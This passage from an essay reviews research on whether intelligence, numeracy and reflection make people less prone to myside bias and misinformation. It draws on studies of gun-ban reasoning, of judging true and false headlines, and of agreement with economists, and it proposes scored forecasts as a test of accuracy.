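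The gap depends on how sure people already were. Someone who was only 60% sure that bans reduce crime should give this study a 65% chance of being sound, and a study with the opposite result a 74% chance. People who have read more about a subject may hold firmer opinions, so able people could look more biased in such experiments even if they didn't care about their party.

The correct answer to Kahan's problem depends only on the numbers in the table, but people's prior beliefs affect whether they check their answer. An accountant who finds that a small shop made a million pounds last week will quite reasonably add up the figures again. Kahan and colleagues noticed a similar effect in their data. People of average politics were 26 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the table showed that the ban increased crime, and the researchers suggested that many people on both sides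 expected such a ban to fail.

Tappin, Rand and the psychologist Gordon Pennycook made this objection in detail and ran three experiments that measured what people already believed about the facts. Political identity still influenced how people judged evidence, but no more strongly among reflective people than among others. Prior beliefs, however, generally influenced reflective people more. Yu and Opfer found something similar when they used people's earlier opinions instead of their party. Numerate people did better when the numbers agreed with their opinion, as much for the skin cream as for the gun ban. Parties don't take positions on skin cream, so group loyalty can't be the reason.

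Yu and Opfer hadn't planned this analysis, and their participants were right only 49.9% of the time overall, so many may have been guessing. Stagnaro and colleagues also measured prior beliefs and found that they had an effect of about 6 points, which was no larger among numerate people. It is therefore uncertain whether able people rely more on what they already believe. If they do, the effect on accuracy depends on whether those beliefs are mostly true.

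### True and false headlines

Nobody knows for certain how a ban on concealed handguns affects crime, but we can usually find out whether a news story is false. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) combined raw data from 31 American experiments in which 11,561 people judged whether headlines were true. About 68% of their 256,337 judgements were correct.

The analysis measures how well people tell true headlines from false ones separately from how readily they believe headlines in general. A count of correct answers mixes the two. Suppose Julia and Karl each judge ten true headlines and ten false ones. Julia believes nine of the true ones and six of the false ones, while Karl believes four of the true ones and one of the false ones. Both get 13 out of 20 right, and they are equally good at telling true from false, but Julia tends to believe headlines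 and Karl tends to doubt them. A course that made Julia answer like Karl would make her better at rejecting false headlines and worse at accepting true ones, without improving her ability to tell them apart.

The first column of figures in the table shows how each factor was related to the ability to tell true from false. The average person scored 1.19 on this ability, and someone who was guessing would score 0. A positive number in the second column means a greater tendency to answer "true".

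| Factor | Telling true from false | Tendency to answer "true" |
|---|---|---|
| Higher score on the Cognitive Reflection Test | 0.66 | −0.19 |
| Greater age | 0.38 | −0.19 |
| More education | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Republican instead of Democrat | −0.42 | 0.12 |
| Headline suits the person's politics | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Extra effect of politics among people with higher reflection scores | 0.04 | 0.16 |

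People who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test were clearly better at telling true headlines from false ones, and this held for Democrats and Republicans. Education made almost no difference, and educated people were slightly more trusting. The test isn't an IQ test, though it depends partly on the same abilities, so these results are only indirect evidence about IQ.

The last row gives Kahan some support. Reflective people were more inclined than others to believe headlines that suited their politics and to reject those that didn't. Sultan and colleagues recommend caution because the effect is small and large studies designed to find it have not. Familiarity may also explain some of the effect of politics, since people see more of the stories their own side shares, and familiar headlines seem truer.

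Research on health claims has found the same mixture. The review *Susceptibility to digital health misinformation* reports that reflection and numeracy help people recognize false claims, but that myside bias is a better predictor than either of who will believe them. In *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, belief in pseudoscience was the factor most closely related to people's ability to tell true health claims from false ones, though its effect was modest.

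The best figure for conspiracy theories is still from the CART, where scepticism correlates at 0.34 with intelligence. This means that the person with the higher intelligence score in a pair will be the more sceptical one about 61% of the time. That is a larger advantage than most studies have found in avoiding myside bias, possibly because ability helps people notice that a story is implausible when they have no strong wish to believe it. However, the subtest's designers had to decide which conspiracy theories are false, and occasionally a real conspiracy comes to light.

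The headline experiments have a similar weakness. Researchers mostly take false headlines from fact-checkers and true ones from mainstream newspapers. Fact-checkers choose which stories to check, and the stories they find false more often favour Republicans, which could explain part of the gap between the parties. In nearly every experiment, half the headlines were false, a far higher share than most people see in their daily reading, so a suspicious person does better in these experiments than in ordinary life.

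### Agreement with economists

On many contested questions, researchers can't check the facts directly, so they use expert opinion instead. *What Makes People Think Like Economists?*, by the economist Bryan Caplan, compared the views of American economists and the public and found systematic differences. Well-educated people, men, and people whose income had risen over the previous five years thought more like economists.

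In 2010 Caplan and Stephen Miller added intelligence to the comparison, using a large national survey that includes a short verbal test. *Higher intelligence associated with "thinking like an economist"* (Jarrett, 2010) reports that people with higher scores were more optimistic about the economy and saw more benefit in free markets, foreign trade, foreign workers and producing more with less labour. Assuming education can't raise IQ, intelligence had more than twice the overall effect of education on these beliefs.

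*Intelligence Makes People Think Like Economists*, Caplan's own summary on his blog Bet On It, reports that intelligence was the best predictor overall because it mattered for all four kinds of belief, but it wasn't the best predictor of any one of them. Party, ideology and being male were better predictors of opinions about markets, and education was the best predictor of opinions about foreigners. One would expect this from Spearman's algebra.

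Caplan and Miller concluded that the agreement between economists and intelligent non-economists is another reason to think that economists are right and the public is wrong. That follows only if high scorers reached their views independently of what shaped economists' views. Universities choose economics students partly by tests and examinations, so economists are high scorers too. They also tend to have secure, well-paid jobs, and a person whose job is safe from foreign competition may find it easier to like free trade. The finding that a rise in income makes people think more like economists also suggests that personal circumstances affect these views, since people learn nothing about the effects of tariffs from a pay rise.

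A British study found that more intelligent people held economic views further from the centre, according to its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Cognitive ability predicts economic extremism* (2022). This held in two samples of 700 people and in a long-running study of 11,563, with standardized effects between 0.12 and 0.4. Some of these people may be further from the centre because they agree with economists where the public doesn't. But if able people hold such views on both the left and the right, they can't all be correct when they disagree about a fact, such as whether rent controls reduce the supply of housing.

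A later post on Bet On It quotes a review that links higher test scores to less conservative views on social questions and more conservative views on economic ones. Whether a researcher finds that high scorers have truer beliefs about economics therefore depends on whether the researcher counts the free-market answers or the opposite ones as correct.

### When experts stand in for the truth

How much agreement with experts reveals about accuracy depends on how often the experts are right. Suppose that economists are right on a share *p* of a list of yes-or-no questions, and that a member of the public agrees with them on a share *a*. If people are no more likely to disagree with economists when economists are wrong, the share of questions that this person gets right is

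*ap* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*)

Suppose a high scorer agrees with economists 80% of the time and a low scorer 60% of the time. If economists are right on 95% of the questions, the high scorer is right on 77% and the low scorer on 59%. If economists are right on 75%, the figures are 65% and 55%, so a 20-point gap in agreement becomes a 10-point gap in accuracy. If economists do no better than chance, both people are right half the time.

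The formula may overstate high scorers' accuracy, because they could share the experts' mistakes. Suppose economists are right about 15 of 20 yes-or-no questions. One person agrees with economists on 16 questions, including all five that economists get wrong, and so answers 11 correctly. Another agrees on only 12, but disagrees on all five that economists get wrong, and so answers 17 correctly. Real people won't differ this neatly, but a researcher who judged the two only by their agreement with experts would rank them in the wrong order.

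The first version of the calculation is close enough for well-established facts, such as the effect of vaccines on measles, because experts are very rarely wrong about them. It is much less reliable on policy questions, where experts disagree with each other and have their own political opinions.

High scorers may also agree with experts because they trust them, without understanding the experts' reasons. This is a perfectly good way to reach true beliefs. Kahan and colleagues point out that even scientists rely on far more science than they could explain, and that ordinary people are good at working out "who knows what about what". In the headline experiments, people's ability to tell true from false rose by 0.44 on the scale in the table when the source's name appeared beside the headline, and Republicans gained more than Democrats. The name of the newspaper that printed a story is useful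 evidence about whether the story is true, even though it gives no insight into the story itself.

However, trust in the right experts may come from a person's surroundings. Someone whose friends all went to university will hear from people they like that vaccines are safe, and will believe it without weighing the evidence. If high scorers mostly live among such people, their true beliefs depend partly on their surroundings, and they will also be wrong on questions their circle gets wrong.

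Researchers could test whether high scorers have more insight or defer to experts by asking people both what they believe and what they think most experts believe. If high scorers are more accurate only on subjects where they know the expert view, they are probably deferring to it. If they are also more accurate on questions where they don't know the expert view, or where they rejected an expert view that later proved mistaken, that would be better evidence of insight.

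### What forecasts could add

Forecasts can be scored without experts deciding what is true. Suppose thirty cities plan to ban concealed handguns next year. Researchers could match each city with a similar one without such a plan, and ask supporters and opponents of the ban for the probability that crime will fall by more in the city with the ban. Two years later, anyone could use the crime figures to calculate a Brier score for each person, so neither side could complain that the other had written the answers. Crime rises and falls for many reasons, so thirty comparisons would be too few to separate people of similar skill, but they would show whether one side was badly wrong.

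The same method works with research that hasn't yet produced a result. Before a trial of a new teaching method or job scheme reports, people who care about the outcome could state what they expect it to find. Recording their probabilities before and after the result would also show how they change their minds. Hanna and Ivan disagree about how far to trust a study, but both should move towards its result, and the record would show whether they did.

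Scoring forecasts also changes people's incentives. Kahan's argument depends on the fact that ordinary people suffer no harm from holding a false belief about climate change but a good deal from holding an unpopular one. A forecaster with a public score has a reason to be accurate, so forecasting records might make people look fairer than they are when they talk politics with friends. If supporters and opponents of gun control gave similar forecasts but very different answers in opinion polls, some of their disagreement in the polls would probably be a show of loyalty.

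Existing forecasting tournaments can't show how much ability helps on contested questions. Most of their questions concerned foreign affairs, where few American volunteers had a party line to defend, so the correlations of 0.2 to 0.3 between ability and accuracy may not hold for abortion or gun control. Organizers could find out by asking forecasters which outcome they hope for before their first forecast. Wishful thinkers would, on average, give the outcomes they hoped for probabilities that were too high, and researchers could check whether people with high test scores did this less.
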